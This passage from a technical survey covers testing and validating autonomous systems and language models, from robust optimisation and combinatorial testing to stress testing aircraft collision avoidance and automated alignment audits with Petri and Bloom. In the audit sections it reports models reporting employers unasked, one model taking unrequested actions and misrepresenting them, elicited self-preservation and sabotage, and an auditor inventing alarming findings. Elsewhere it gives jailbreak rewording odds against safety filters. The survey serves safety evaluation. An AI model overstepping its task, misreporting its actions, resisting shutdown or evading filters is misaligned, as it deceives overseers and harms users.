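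If developers can list the likely changes, they can test each one separately. *CORE-RL* (2026) does this for simulated driving policies, using three values each for mass and friction. It runs each policy for 10,000 episodes in each of the nine combinations. With mass reduced by a quarter, one policy broke its safety requirement in 19.3% of episodes on a slippery surface and 20.0% on a normal one. It almost always completed its task, so a test of task success alone would have missed the problem. The resulting certificates cover only the nine tested combinations, so they provide no guarantee for an even more slippery surface.

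### Guarding against a set of distributions

*Distributionally robust optimisation* builds the possibility of a shift into the choice of solution. The developers specify a set U of plausible distributions, called the ambiguity set, and choose the solution x that minimises

max over Q in U of E_Q[loss(x, s)]

where E_Q is the average over situations drawn from Q. In words, they pick the solution with the best average under the least favourable distribution in the set.

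The two policies from the first section show how the size of the set affects the choice. Policy A had the lower average blocking time, and policy B did better over the worst tenth of situations. If any situation may become up to ten times as common, the least favourable distribution puts all its weight on that worst tenth, so the method chooses B. If conditions then stay as they were, the developers have nearly doubled the average blocking time to get protection they did not need. If any situation may become up to a hundred times as common, only the worst one counts, and A is better again.

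A set based on ratios cannot include situations that were absent from the tests. Many researchers therefore use the *Wasserstein distance*, which measures how far one has to move probability between situations to turn one distribution into another. In the version that Long and colleagues study, a distribution belongs to the set if no part of the probability has to move further than a radius. For the robot's following distance, the method takes the distance that was long enough on, say, 95% of recorded trips and adds two margins:

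following distance = recorded 95% value + r + η

The first margin, r, allows for having only K recorded trips. The second, η, allows for a shift, such as worn tyres that lengthen any stop by at most 30 centimetres. If the recorded value is 2.4 metres, r is 0.17 metres and η is 0.3 metres, the robot keeps 2.87 metres away, and the two margins account for 47 centimetres of that distance.

For r, Long and colleagues give a formula that holds with confidence 1 − β:

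r = (1/m) · √(ln(2/β) / (2K))

Here m is the lowest probability density anywhere in the range of stopping distances. With 1,000 trips, β = 0.05 and m = 0.25 per metre, the radius r is 0.17 metres. If some stopping distances are rare and m is only 0.01, r becomes 4.3 metres, which is too large to be useful on a pavement. Developers seldom know m, so they usually tune the radius on spare data instead. The solution's guarantee then still holds for every distribution in the chosen set, but the real distribution is no longer guaranteed to be in that set.

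More data may not help much when a situation has many factors. *Designing Ambiguity Sets for Distributionally Robust Optimization Using Structural Causal Optimal Transport* (2025) notes that with N samples and d dimensions, the ambiguity set's radius shrinks only in proportion to N^(−1/d). With ten dimensions, halving the radius takes about a thousand times as many samples.

A solution can be made more robust with only a modest loss in its objective when the ambiguity set suits the problem. In an experiment with a 99% reliability target, *Robust Chance-Constrained Optimization using a Continuous Parameter Space Wasserstein-2 Ambiguity Set* (2026) reports that reliability rose from 97.45% to 98.49% as the set grew, and a wider version reached 99.17%. Across the paper's experiments, these gains made the objective 1.59% to 5.44% worse. A larger set adds little protection if it grows in the wrong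 directions. A rival kind of set reached only 96.04% even with a radius hundreds of times larger, although its solver reached the 24-hour limit.

At the other extreme, the set can become so large that the data hardly matter. *Calibrating Ambiguity Set via Diagnostic Transport for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) describes a purchasing problem in which the search for a reliable radius may enlarge the set until it includes every possible distribution. The fully protective decision is then to buy enough to cover the highest possible demand.

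The approach's main weakness is that developers must decide in advance how far conditions might shift. *Robust satisficing* doesn't require this decision. Developers instead choose a loss they can accept and look for the solution whose loss grows most slowly as conditions move away from the data. *Statistical Properties of Robust Satisficing* (2024) gives a bound equal to the usual one plus a multiple of the shift distance. This bound is useful for comparing solutions, but calculating a numerical guarantee requires the shift distance, which is unknown.

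### Giving the operating conditions probabilities

Developers can try to describe the real distribution of situations instead of guarding against many possible ones. Regulators and engineers already define an *operational design domain*, the conditions in which a system is approved to work, but they usually list these conditions without their frequencies. In *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, Wiesbrock (2026) proposes assigning a probability to each combination of conditions and drawing the tests from the resulting distribution.

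The report's opening example is a classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. One tester uses 900 cats and 100 dogs and measures 94% accuracy. Another uses 100 cats and 900 dogs and measures 86%. If the contract requires 90%, the same classifier passes one test and fails the other. Germany has about four cats for every three dogs, so the accuracy there is 90.7%.

Nobody could enter a probability for every combination by hand. Wiesbrock's method works in four steps:

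1. List the things that can occur, such as kinds of track, signals and weather, and divide each into classes.
2. Give the frequency of each class separately, for instance how often it rains.
3. Describe how factors depend on each other, for instance that high-speed lines have gentler curves.
4. Let an algorithm compute a full probability model, then draw test cases from it and fill in exact values.

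The number of tests needed depends on the required precision. To measure a failure rate of about 0.1% to within 0.05 percentage points at 95% confidence, Wiesbrock's formula gives about 15,400 tests. Developers can also reuse old tests by weighting each class by its real frequency divided by its frequency in the tests. The first tester's dogs would each count 4.3 times and the cats 0.63 times, which gives the correct 90.7%. This figure is less certain than one based on 1,000 images would normally be, because the result for dogs depends on only 100 of them.

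The weakness is in steps 2 and 3. Suppose 5% of trips are icy and 5% go through dense crowds. If the two are independent, both occur on 0.25% of trips. If the crowds gather only at a winter market, the figure could be as high as 5%, twenty times as many. The separate frequencies are the same in both cases, so the result depends on somebody correctly describing the link between ice and crowds. A condition missing from the list also gets a probability of zero.

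Wiesbrock accepts that the model will be approximate but argues that any approximation is better than none, citing experiments in which even rough models beat tests chosen by combination. But a poor approximation can increase the error. If the first tester wrongly believed that nine animals in ten were dogs, reweighting would turn a result that was 3.3 points too high into one that was 4.7 points too low. The method has so far been tried only in an exploratory study on a rudimentary railway model, and it has not yet been compared with conventional testing. It does make the assumed frequencies explicit, so a customer or auditor can check them against records.

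### When the solution changes the situations it meets

Even accurate records describe conditions before the new solution came into use. Pedestrians who take advantage of a cautious robot, for example, may force it to keep an even greater distance. *Performative Scenario Optimization* looks for a solution that is still the best choice in the conditions it creates. Let φ(x) be the best solution for the situations that arise while x is in use. The aim is to find an x* with

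x* = φ(x*)

The method deploys a solution, samples the situations that follow, optimises on them, deploys the result and repeats. In a simple invented case, when the deployed following distance is x metres, the best distance for the situations that follow is φ(x) = 1 + 0.5x metres. Starting from 1 metre, the developers would move to 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875 metres and approach 2. If people react more strongly and φ(x) = 1 + 1.2x, the distances are 1, 2.2, 3.6 and 5.4 metres, and they never converge. The convergence proof requires that a change in the solution changes the best response by a smaller amount, as in the first case.

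At each round, the scenario theorem bounds the new solution's failure rate only in the conditions that the old solution created. Once the new solution is in use, the conditions change again. The old and new conditions converge only as successive solutions become nearly identical.

The paper's example is a filter that blocks attempts to talk a language model into harmful answers. Attackers reword their prompts, the defender retrains the filter on the new ones, and in the simulation the filter soon stabilised. However, the formula for the attackers' response maximises a quantity that must be large for the filter to classify a prompt correctly. As written, it moves malicious prompts further into the blocked region, so the result is weak evidence that the filter would stabilise against attackers who want to get through. Real attackers may also react too strongly for the proof to apply, and every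 round of the method exposes the public to an unfinished solution.

Other methods have to deal with solutions that nobody has tried. *Decision-Dependent Distributionally Robust Optimization with Application to Dynamic Pricing* (2025) studies a seller whose price affects demand. Part of the radius of the paper's ambiguity set depends on how far an untried price can be from the nearest tried one. Observing more customers at the tried prices does not reduce that part.

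A developer who has settled on one solution can take the simpler option of sampling again after deployment. *Audited Selective Verification for Risk-Controlled N-1 Thermal Contingency Screening under Deployment Shift* (2026) takes this approach for electricity grids, where the controller itself influences the power flows it will face. Reweighting historical data would require the ratio of new to old frequencies, which is unknown, so the method calibrates on a fresh sample from current operation. The robot's developer would run a supervised pilot until people were used to the robot, then count failures on new trips. The resulting bound would hold for as long as people kept behaving the same way.

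### When nobody can supply probabilities

In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, which people can measure, from uncertainty, which they cannot. Lehman, Meyerson and colleagues (2025) argue in *Evolution and The Knightian Blindspot of Machine Learning* that machine learning largely ignores uncertainty of this kind. Its usual methods assume that the world will resemble the training data, or that researchers can specify in advance how it will vary.

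One example is an agent that has learned to tell edible mushrooms from deadly ones by cap size and thickness. It meets an unknown species whose measurements fall among those of edible ones. If the agent's network generalises smoothly, the agent will eat the mushroom, but a sensible forager would leave it alone. Detecting that something is new doesn't solve the problem, because the right response depends on the context.

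Optimising for the known risks can make the unknown ones worse. An aircraft that carries exactly enough fuel for its route is slightly more efficient on every normal flight, but has no reserve if a flight doesn't go as planned. Lehman and colleagues also cite the mortgage crisis of 2007, when lenders relied on models that assumed defaults on risky loans would not become highly correlated. A test set built on the same assumptions as the training scenarios would miss this kind of weakness.

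The economist Milton Friedman rejected Knight's distinction and held that we may treat people as if they assigned a probability to every conceivable event. An observer can always state a probability, and making a decision may require one. But a bound on V requires probabilities that match real frequencies, and we have no assurance that a number invented for an event nobody has imagined will match.

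Lehman and colleagues recommend learning from evolution, which keeps producing varied organisms, and those that cannot cope with unforeseen conditions die out. Zebra mussels from Europe, for example, spread rapidly through the North American Great Lakes. But the mussels are survivors of a process that involved countless failures, and a robot company cannot let most of its designs fail in public. It could keep several different policies and test them on incidents that occurred after training, but this would show only how they handle past surprises.

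*Robust decision making*, a set of methods that researchers at RAND did much to develop, offers planners a more practical procedure. They simulate each candidate plan in many possible futures without first agreeing how likely each future is. They then look for the conditions in which a plan does badly, revise it and compare the trade-offs. One common measure is *regret*, the difference between a plan's result and the best result that any plan achieves in the same future. An invented example gives the percentage of parcels delivered on time:

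| Plan | Conditions as today | Icier winters | Twice as many parcels | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast robots | 98 | 60 | 86 | 31 |
| Robots with spare capacity | 92 | 88 | 85 | 6 |
| Winter-proof robots | 80 | 91 | 72 | 18 |

The plan with spare capacity is never the best, but it is always within 6 points of the best. If the company were 90% sure that conditions would stay as they are, and split the remaining 10% equally among the other conditions, the fast robots would average 95.5%, against 91.5% for the plan with spare capacity. The planners can therefore ask how likely icy winters would have to be to change the decision, which is easier than agreeing on an exact probability.

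Choosing which futures to test still affects the comparison in some of the ways that assigning them probabilities would. Leaving out icy winters reduces the fast robots' largest regret to zero, while adding an extreme future can determine the result. The simulations also rely on models that people built, so they can reveal unexpected combinations of the factors in the model, but not the effect of a factor that nobody included.

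## Covering combinations of conditions systematically

Random draws seldom include rare combinations of conditions. Suppose 5% of the robot's trips are icy, 5% go through dense crowds and 30% take place after dark, all independently. The three conditions coincide on 0.075% of trips, so the developers would need about 1,300 random trips, on average, to see one icy, crowded night. In *combinatorial testing*, the developers instead list the factors that might matter and give each a few values. They then choose tests so that, for any t factors, every combination of their values appears in at least one test. They don't need to know how often any combination occurs.

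A set of tests with this property is a *covering array*. Here is one for three factors with two values each and t = 2:

| Test | Surface | Light | Pavement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dry | Day | Quiet |
| 2 | Dry | Night | Crowded |
| 3 | Icy | Day | Crowded |
| 4 | Icy | Night | Quiet |

We can check it by taking two columns at a time. The surface and light columns contain all four possible pairs: dry–day, dry–night, icy–day and icy–night. The same is true of surface and pavement, and of light and pavement. Each test covers three pairs, so the four tests cover all 12. A robot that fails whenever the pavement is icy and crowded will fail test 3, but one that fails only on icy, crowded nights will pass all four tests. Catching that failure requires t = 3, which with only three factors means testing all eight combinations.

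The savings grow with the number of factors. *Practical Combinatorial Testing*, a NIST guide (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010), gives the standard example of ten factors with two values each, which have 1,024 full combinations. There are 120 ways to choose three factors and eight settings for each choice, so the tests must cover 960 triples. Each test covers 120 of them. Eight tests would be enough if no triple appeared twice, but with ten factors some repetition is unavoidable. The guide's array covers all 960 in 13 tests.

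For n factors with v values each, the number of tests grows in proportion to

v^t · log n

Raising t by one therefore multiplies the number of tests by about v, and doubling v at t = 4 multiplies it by 16. Adding factors has a much smaller effect. Going from 20 factors to 400 only doubles the number of tests, because log 400 is twice log 20. NIST advises testers to keep the number of values per factor below about ten, but considers hundreds of factors manageable. For 20 factors with ten values each, Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo estimate in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (2004) that about 20,000 tests can cover every combination of four factors, whereas covering every combination of all 20 would take 10^20 tests.

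Random testing covers most combinations quickly but needs many more tests to reach the last few. For ten factors with four values each, Kuhn and colleagues cover every combination of values for any three factors with 151 planned tests, whereas random generation takes more than 900. If all values are equally likely to be chosen, 151 random tests cover about 91% of these combinations.

### How many factors it takes to cause a failure

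If no failure needs more than t factors, covering every combination of t factors is as good as testing every full combination. To find out how large t must be, NIST researchers went through records of real software failures and counted how many conditions had to hold at once to trigger each one. A microwave oven that fails only at high power with the timer set to 20 minutes counts as two. Kuhn and colleagues give these results:

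| Software | One factor | At most two | At most three | Most factors needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | 66% | 97% | 99% | 4 |
| Web browser | 29% | 76% | 95% | 6 |
| Web server | 42% | 70% | 89% | 6 |
| NASA scientific database | 68% | 93% | 98% | 4 |
| Network security | 17% | 62% | 87% | 5 |

A possible reason is that most decisions in ordinary code depend on few variables. Of 7,685 branching conditions in aircraft software, 74% used a single variable and 99.3% used at most four. This can't be the whole explanation, because most of the systems in the table had failures that involved more factors than we would expect from the branching conditions.

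Based on such figures, NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* calls testing all four- to six-way combinations "effectively exhaustive", while warning that it does not guarantee finding every defect. The evidence is incomplete, because only 109 of 342 medical-device recalls came with enough detail to count the conditions. The records also contain only failures that somebody noticed, and people are least likely to notice a fault that needs eight conditions at once. Kuhn and colleagues add two cautions that apply to a pavement robot. The method may work less well for software whose behaviour depends on sequences of events, and testers must divide continuous inputs into classes.

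A learned system may fail only when many conditions occur together. A neural network's output depends on sums over many inputs, rather than on a line of code that checks two variables and ignores the rest, so small effects can add up. Suppose the robot's network recognises a pedestrian with a margin of 1.0, and dusk, drizzle, glare, a dirty lens and vibration each reduce the margin by 0.22. With any four of these conditions, the margin is still 0.12 and the robot detects the pedestrian, but with all five it falls below zero and detection fails. If each condition instead reduced the margin by 0.06, it would take 17 of them to cause a failure.

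Gradual effects are easier to predict. In *TestifAI*, Arif, Botoeva and colleagues (2026) tested image and language classifiers under one or two disturbances at a time, such as blur and changed brightness. They then trained a second model on the results to predict accuracy under three or four disturbances, with an overall error below 7%. Developers could use such predictions to decide which untested conditions to examine, but an error of several percentage points is far too large to show that a failure rate is below 0.1%.

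### Situation coverage for robots

Software engineers often measure how much of a program their tests cover, for instance as the share of its lines that the tests have run. If a robot's software has no code for handling snow, its tests can score 100% on this measure without including snow. Alexander and colleagues therefore propose measuring *situation coverage*, the share of a defined list of external conditions that the tests have included.

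Alexander and colleagues use a simulated self-driving car as their worked example. A junction can have a road in any of four directions, which gives 15 possible shapes. The other road users are cars, bicycles, lorries and pedestrians. If the car must interact with each type of road user at each shape of junction, the testers have 60 combinations to cover. Alexander and colleagues suggest counting a combination, such as a lorry at a T-junction, only when the car has to act to avoid breaking a traffic rule with respect to the lorry. Putting both on the same map is not enough, since the lorry may never reach the junction. The stricter check is better, but testers can't always predict which combinations a run will cover.

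Alexander and colleagues accept that testers could tick all 60 boxes and still miss a fault, and they advise against relying on coverage alone. For example, the car might time its turn to fit neatly around a turning lorry without allowing for the lorry's length. Whether this causes a collision depends on the timing and on where each vehicle comes from, and the boxes record neither.

Adding more boxes helps only if the car behaves the same way throughout each box. Li and colleagues tested eight autopilots. Five of them, including all four that used end-to-end AI, sometimes passed a hard test but failed an easier version of it. When a test restarted partway through a manoeuvre, none of the eight behaved consistently while accelerating, and only one did while braking.

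An autopilot's behaviour at a given speed can depend heavily on what the car was doing beforehand. The Apollo autopilot needed 26 metres more to stop from 27.5 metres per second when the test began at that speed than when it had already braked from 30. In another test, the Carla autopilot started at 5 metres per second and crossed a junction safely. When the researchers restarted it partway along the same path, at the speed it had reached there, it accelerated less and hit an approaching car. A box labelled "approaches at 27.5 metres per second" would therefore also have to specify the car's earlier motion.

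Some tests are also too easy to be informative. Suppose two cars approach a merge at the same speed and collide only if both are within 5 metres of the merge point at once. If their distances from it differ by more than 10 metres, the tested car passes even if it ignores the other car. Li and colleagues want tests that the car would fail if it kept its speed.

They conclude that current methods cannot provide strong enough safety guarantees, and that developers should design autopilots to behave consistently in these ways. A few tests at the hardest manageable settings would then cover a large block of easier situations. They tested open autopilots in simulated merges, lane changes and junctions. Commercial systems may behave more consistently, but a developer would have to check.

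### Changing the question but not the answer

For a language model, the factors include the wording of a question, its layout and the surrounding context. Testers can change "30 minutes" to "half an hour", relabel the options in a multiple-choice question or add a sentence about who is asking. The right answer stays the same, so they don't have to work out a new one for each test. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) distinguishes such tests from running the same prompt again, which checks only whether the result is repeatable. It also cites a finding that reformatting alone could change the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B, a model from 2023, by up to 76 percentage points.

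In *The Wording Effect*, Thakur, An and colleagues (2026) tested eight open models on problems from three benchmarks, rewording each problem about 20 times on average. Microsoft's Phi-4 solved 93.4% of a set of school mathematics problems in their original wording. It answered at least one version correctly for 99.2% of the problems, but every version correctly for only 38.2%.

A model can score 38.2% even if a typical rewording lowers its accuracy by far less than 55 points. If it had a 93.4% chance of answering each version correctly, independently of the others, it would get a problem and 20 rewordings all right only 24% of the time. Thakur and colleagues also found that strong models lose more from rewording than they gain. This is partly because a model that already scores 93.4% can gain at most 6.6 points. Language models wrote and checked the rewordings, and the researchers did not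 compare those checks with human judgement.

The method of scoring can matter more than the wording. In *There Is No Neutral Harness*, Parupudi (2026) gave 12 open models the same 3,679 multiple-choice questions in 26 reasonable test set-ups. Some set-ups read the answer from the text the model wrote, while others took the option to which the model assigned the highest probability. One model, gemma4-31b, scored from 31% to 89% depending on the set-up, and across the 12 models the choice of scoring method put more correct answers at risk than any other choice. This sensitivity to scoring is a serious problem for anyone comparing published scores, but it is less relevant to behaviour in use, because users see only the text, not the probabilities.

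*Format Sensitivity Index* (2026) analyses 140,000 answers and attributes much of the difference in accuracy between prompt formats to answers that the scoring program could not read. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) warns that in safety tests, the format can change the conclusion about whether a model shows social bias.

Average scores often change much less when testers vary only the wording. In *SecJev* (2026), a study of models for security decisions, one paraphrase per question lowered average accuracy by less than one point, although 2–5% of individual answers changed. Some results changed more than the average, including a drop from 91% to 85% on one task for the smallest model. In *PersistBench* (2026), which tests how assistants misuse stored memories, paraphrasing changed the failure rate of Claude 4.5 Sonnet from 36% to 34% and that of Gemini 3 Pro from 68% to 76%. With 50 samples,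 the larger change amounts to four answers. Two older 7-billion-parameter models lost 6 to 10 points on science questions in *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025).

### Finding faults and measuring failure rates

The main objection to coverage is that it doesn't provide a failure rate. Suppose the robot fails on every icy, crowded night and on no other trips. The 13-test array for ten factors includes that combination at least once, so the robot fails at least 8% of the tests, but in use it fails on 0.075% of trips. Passing all 13 tests doesn't put an upper limit on the violation probability either. A robot that fails whenever a dog is nearby can pass them all if nobody listed dogs as a factor. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) explains that the method compares sets of conditions and does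 not use probabilities.

The coverage figure also depends on who wrote the list. A company that finds snow hard to test can reach 100% by removing it.

Alexander and colleagues reply that the purpose of coverage is to find faults. They also doubt that testers can safely ignore combinations that seem rare, because any estimate of real frequencies will be at least slightly wrong. With a safety target of one in a million, testers might need to estimate a situation's probability at one in 100 million before leaving it out. Anyone who calls a set of tests adequate is already claiming that it covers enough situations, and a written list at least lets other people see what is missing.

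Coverage is useful during development, when the team can still fix the failures it finds. The array exposes the icy-night failure within 13 tests, compared with about 1,300 random trips. Once the team has frozen the policy and needs a failure rate, it should switch to fresh trips drawn from the operating distribution. Coverage can support a claim directly when the requirement is a finite list, such as that the robot must start with every supported pair of battery and motor, but only if each pair behaves the same way every time.

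How to test a language model depends on who words the requests. If a model wrongly complies with a harmful request in one wording out of 20, a random sample of users' wordings will show a failure rate of about 5%. Someone who tries 50 independent wordings has a 92% chance of getting the model to comply at least once.

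## Searching for situations that cause failure

A covering array fixes every test before the first one runs, so it can't follow up a near miss. If the robot stops just short of a pedestrian on a wet pavement, an icy pavement is an obvious thing to try next. Failure search, which engineers call *falsification*, automates this in a loop:

1. Propose a situation.
2. Run the solution in it.
3. Measure how close the solution came to failing.
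4. Use the result to propose the next situation, and repeat until a failure appears or the budget runs out.

The search for failures, called falsification, normally runs in simulation because the failures it looks for include the robot hitting people. Kochenderfer and colleagues group falsification with failure-rate estimation because both test the system in a sample of situations.

The third step needs a numerical score. If the robot must stay at least 0.5 metres from every person, the score for a trip can be the smallest gap minus 0.5 metres, so a negative score is a failure. In the example below, a person steps out from behind a parked van and the robot brakes at once. It needs 1 metre to stop on dry paving, 1.4 metres on wet paving and 2.9 metres on ice, but the search program receives only the scores. In each round, it runs two situations, keeps the one with the lower score and makes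 two variations of it for the next round.

| Round | Surface | Distance at which the person steps out | Smallest gap | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Wet | 5 m | 3.6 m | 3.1 |
| 1 | Dry | 4 m | 3.0 m | 2.5 |
| 2 | Wet | 4 m | 2.6 m | 2.1 |
| 2 | Dry | 3 m | 2.0 m | 1.5 |
| 3 | Dry | 2 m | 1.0 m | 0.5 |
| 3 | Icy | 3 m | 0.1 m | −0.4 |

On the sixth run the robot stops 10 centimetres from the person, which is a failure. The first five runs all passed, so a program that recorded only passes and failures would have had nothing to guide its search.

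### What the score can and cannot guide

*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) describes how to derive a score from a requirement written in temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "the gap is always at least 0.5 metres". Such scores can mislead when a requirement combines quantities of different sizes. Suppose two aircraft must never be within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same moment. Enough separation in either direction is safe, so the score at each moment is the larger of the two margins. If the aircraft are 3,000 feet apart horizontally and 400 feet apart vertically, the margins are 2,500 and 300 feet, and the score is 2,500. Moving the aircraft 200 feet closer vertically doesn't change the score, so the score can't guide the search in that direction. Rescaling the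 margins or scoring each one separately can help.

A score can also stay flat until the failure occurs. The robot that gives way only to moving things may keep the same distance from a slow pedestrian as from a fast one, then fail when the pedestrian stands still. The earlier scores give the search no reason to try a stationary pedestrian, so it finds this failure only by luck.

Some failures are also useless to the developers. The easiest way to lower the score in the table is to make the person step out closer to the robot, and at half a metre no policy could stop in time. Corso and colleagues describe searches that steer away from such cases by penalising unlikely situations or simulated road users who break traffic laws.

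### Choosing the next situation

Random search draws each situation independently and doesn't use the scores. Evolutionary algorithms keep a population of situations, combine the low-scoring ones and change some details at random. For example, they might combine the icy surface from one near miss with the parked van from another.

Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model to the scores so far. The model predicts the score of each untested situation and estimates how uncertain that prediction is. The program then tests a situation that will probably score low, or one whose predicted score is very uncertain. In reinforcement learning, the program trains an opponent that controls the pedestrians and other disturbances from moment to moment.

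| Method | What it needs | Where it stalls |
|---|---|---|
| Random search | Only a pass or fail for each run | Rare failures: one in 10,000 takes 10,000 runs on average |
| Evolutionary algorithm | A score for each complete run, and many runs | Can settle on variations of one near miss, with no guarantee of finding a failure |
| Bayesian optimisation | A score, and runs slow enough to justify the modelling | Situations with many factors, or very large numbers of runs |
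| Reinforcement learning | A reward, a simulator that advances step by step, and usually access to its state | Can need a great many runs, and training can be unstable |

A program that accepts only lower scores can get stuck at a near miss when the actual failure is in a quite different situation. *Simulated annealing* sometimes accepts a higher score, with probability e^(−βΔ), where Δ is the increase and β is a setting. With β = 2 per metre, the program accepts an increase of half a metre 37% of the time and an increase of 2 metres 2% of the time.

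Long trips are a problem for any method that plans the whole trip in advance, because the number of possible trips multiplies with every extra second. Reinforcement learning handles long trips better because it learns a rule for choosing the next disturbance, and it also handles randomness that the opponent does not control. Path-planning methods save partial trips and extend them, but they need a simulator that can restart from the middle of a trip or replay it exactly.

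### Near-collisions between aircraft

*Adaptive stress testing* searches for the most likely failure. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, applied it to prototypes of ACAS X, a US system that warns pilots of a possible collision and tells them to climb, descend or hold their course. The opponent in the search controls how the simulated pilots fly when they are not following one of these instructions. Its total reward for a simulated flight is

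Σ log p(x_t | s_t) + R if a near-collision occurs, or Σ log p(x_t | s_t) − d if not

where p(x_t | s_t) is the likelihood of the pilots' actions at time t given the state of the flight, R is a fixed bonus and d is the closest distance between the aircraft. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying likelihoods, so among flights that end in a near-collision, the likeliest one earns the most.

The bonus has to be large enough. Suppose the logarithms sum to −40 for a flight with a near-collision and −10 for a flight in which the aircraft miss by 20 units. Without a bonus, the totals are −40 and −30, so the miss scores higher. Any bonus above 10 gives the near-collision the higher total.

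The researchers received ACAS X as a compiled program and could not see its internal state. They let the opponent choose only the seed of the simulator's random number generator at each step, since replaying the same seeds reproduces the same flight. A tree search then extended the sequences of seeds that had earned high rewards, with a bonus for those it had rarely tried.

They ran this search from 100 starting positions for two aircraft, with 2,000 simulated flights from each. They drew the positions from a model based on US radar data and chose ones likely to lead to a conflict. A near-collision meant that aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The search found a near-collision from 18 of the 100 positions. With three aircraft and 1,000 flights from each position, it found a near-collision from 25 of 100 positions.

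The opponent was steering the aircraft towards each other, so these percentages are not failure rates. In about 6 million simulated encounters from a related data set, a later version of ACAS X had a near-collision rate of 1.7 per 10,000.

In one failure, two aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds a pilot takes to respond, so the instruction to climb sent the lower aircraft up towards the other. In the three-aircraft tests, ACAS X sometimes told all three to follow the same climb rate, because each had received conflicting messages from the other two. The development team already knew about this problem and was working on it.

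Many of the other failures occurred only when the simulated pilots did things real pilots rarely do, such as manoeuvring hard against an instruction before obeying it. The simulator also left out the early traffic alerts that would make sudden manoeuvres less common. A search for likely failures therefore depends on a good model of how probable different situations are.

Later studies applied the method to other systems. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) replaced the tree search with deep reinforcement learning, which found more probable failures with less effort. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (Moss, Lee and colleagues, 2020) searched for inconsistencies in an aircraft's predicted path and found more failures, and more probable ones, than the methods it was compared with.

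### Automated audits of language models

For a language model, a situation can be a whole conversation, including its instructions, the user's messages and the results of any tools it calls. Researchers use another language model to judge how close a conversation came to a failure, because there is no physical distance to measure.

Anthropic released an open-source tool of this kind, Petri, in October 2025. A researcher writes a *seed instruction* describing what to investigate. An *auditor* model then invents a setting, plays the user and simulates the tools, while the *target* model responds as it would to real people and software. If one approach doesn't work, the auditor can roll the conversation back and try another. A *judge* model scores the finished transcript for traits such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time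 Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) allowed 30 auditor turns per audit in its experiments and disabled rollbacks to simplify measurement.

Anthropic first ran Petri on 14 models with 111 seed instructions. In some tests, the target had a routine task, such as summarising documents for a meeting, and the auditor had hidden evidence of wrongdoing by the target's simulated employer among the files. Some models tried to report the employer without being asked. Some did so even when the company was only putting sugar in sweets or dumping clean water into the ocean. The researchers then changed one factor at a time and found that models reported less often when their instructions gave them less freedom to act, when the company's leaders were not involved and when the supposed offence was harmless.

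Bloom, a companion tool, measures how often a known behaviour occurs (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, *Bloom*, 2025). In four stages, language models work out what the behaviour looks like, write scenarios likely to provoke it, act them out with the target and score each transcript from 1 to 10. The *elicitation rate* is the share of transcripts that score at least 7. The researchers compared 16 models on four behaviours, including self-preservation and sabotage that the model had been told to carry out. Because Bloom designs the scenarios to provoke the behaviour, the elicitation rate is not the rate ordinary users would see.

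To check the judge, Gupta and colleagues scored 40 transcripts by hand. Claude Opus 4.1's scores matched theirs most closely, with a rank correlation of 0.86, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5's at 0.75. With only 40 transcripts, a correlation of 0.86 is uncertain by roughly 0.1 in either direction. The researchers had also refined the judge's instructions by studying these two models' mistakes, which probably raised both correlations.

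A rank correlation measures only whether the judge puts transcripts in the right order. A judge that added two points to every score would have the same correlation, but would turn every 5 into a 7 and raise the elicitation rate. Gupta and colleagues therefore also compared low, medium and high scores, and found that Opus 4.1 agreed with people most consistently at the low and high ends.

Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (January 2026) added 70 seed instructions, for a total of 181, and a filter that makes the auditor rewrite implausible messages. Anthropic ran every seed with two auditors and had three judges score each transcript, giving 1,086 sets of scores per target. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 did best. Grok 4 stood out for taking unrequested actions and then misrepresenting them when questioned. Anthropic warned that the scores are useful mainly for comparing models, because their absolute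 values depend on a largely arbitrary choice of seeds.

*Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Anthropic transferred Petri's development to an independent nonprofit in May 2026. Anthropic wanted other companies to regard the results as neutral, which matters because its own Claude Sonnet 4.5 had narrowly ranked as the lowest-risk model in the first comparison. Petri 3.0, released at the same time, incorporates Bloom and lets users adapt the auditor and the target separately. An add-on called Dish runs the target with the instructions and software it has in real use, which makes the audit harder for the target to recognise. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) also lists adversarial auditing as one of its three main methods, alongside fixed tests and monitoring.

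Developers can also train the auditor, but it may learn to satisfy the judge without finding a real problem. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) rewarded an auditor for transcripts that Petri's judge rated as concerning, and for detecting behaviours they had planted in the target. The auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings or to report conclusions it had not established.

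They had more success when a judge compared two audits of the same target and half the training targets had nothing planted in them. After this training, a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, rarely raised false alarms and scored 72.7 for audit quality, compared with 68.0 for the much larger Claude Opus 4.6.

### Repairing the failures

Developers usually want to fix the failures a search finds, so they add them to the training scenarios, retrain the solution, check that it now handles those cases and search again. They have to run the second search on the retrained solution because its weaknesses may differ from the original's.

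A system can pass the cases it used to fail even if the cause of those failures remains. Suppose the robot's developers retrain it on the icy failure in the table, and it learns to drive more slowly on ice, which cuts its stopping distance from 2.9 to 2.4 metres. When the person steps out 3 metres ahead, the robot now stops 0.6 metres from the person and passes. If the person steps out 2.8 metres ahead, it stops 0.4 metres away and still fails.

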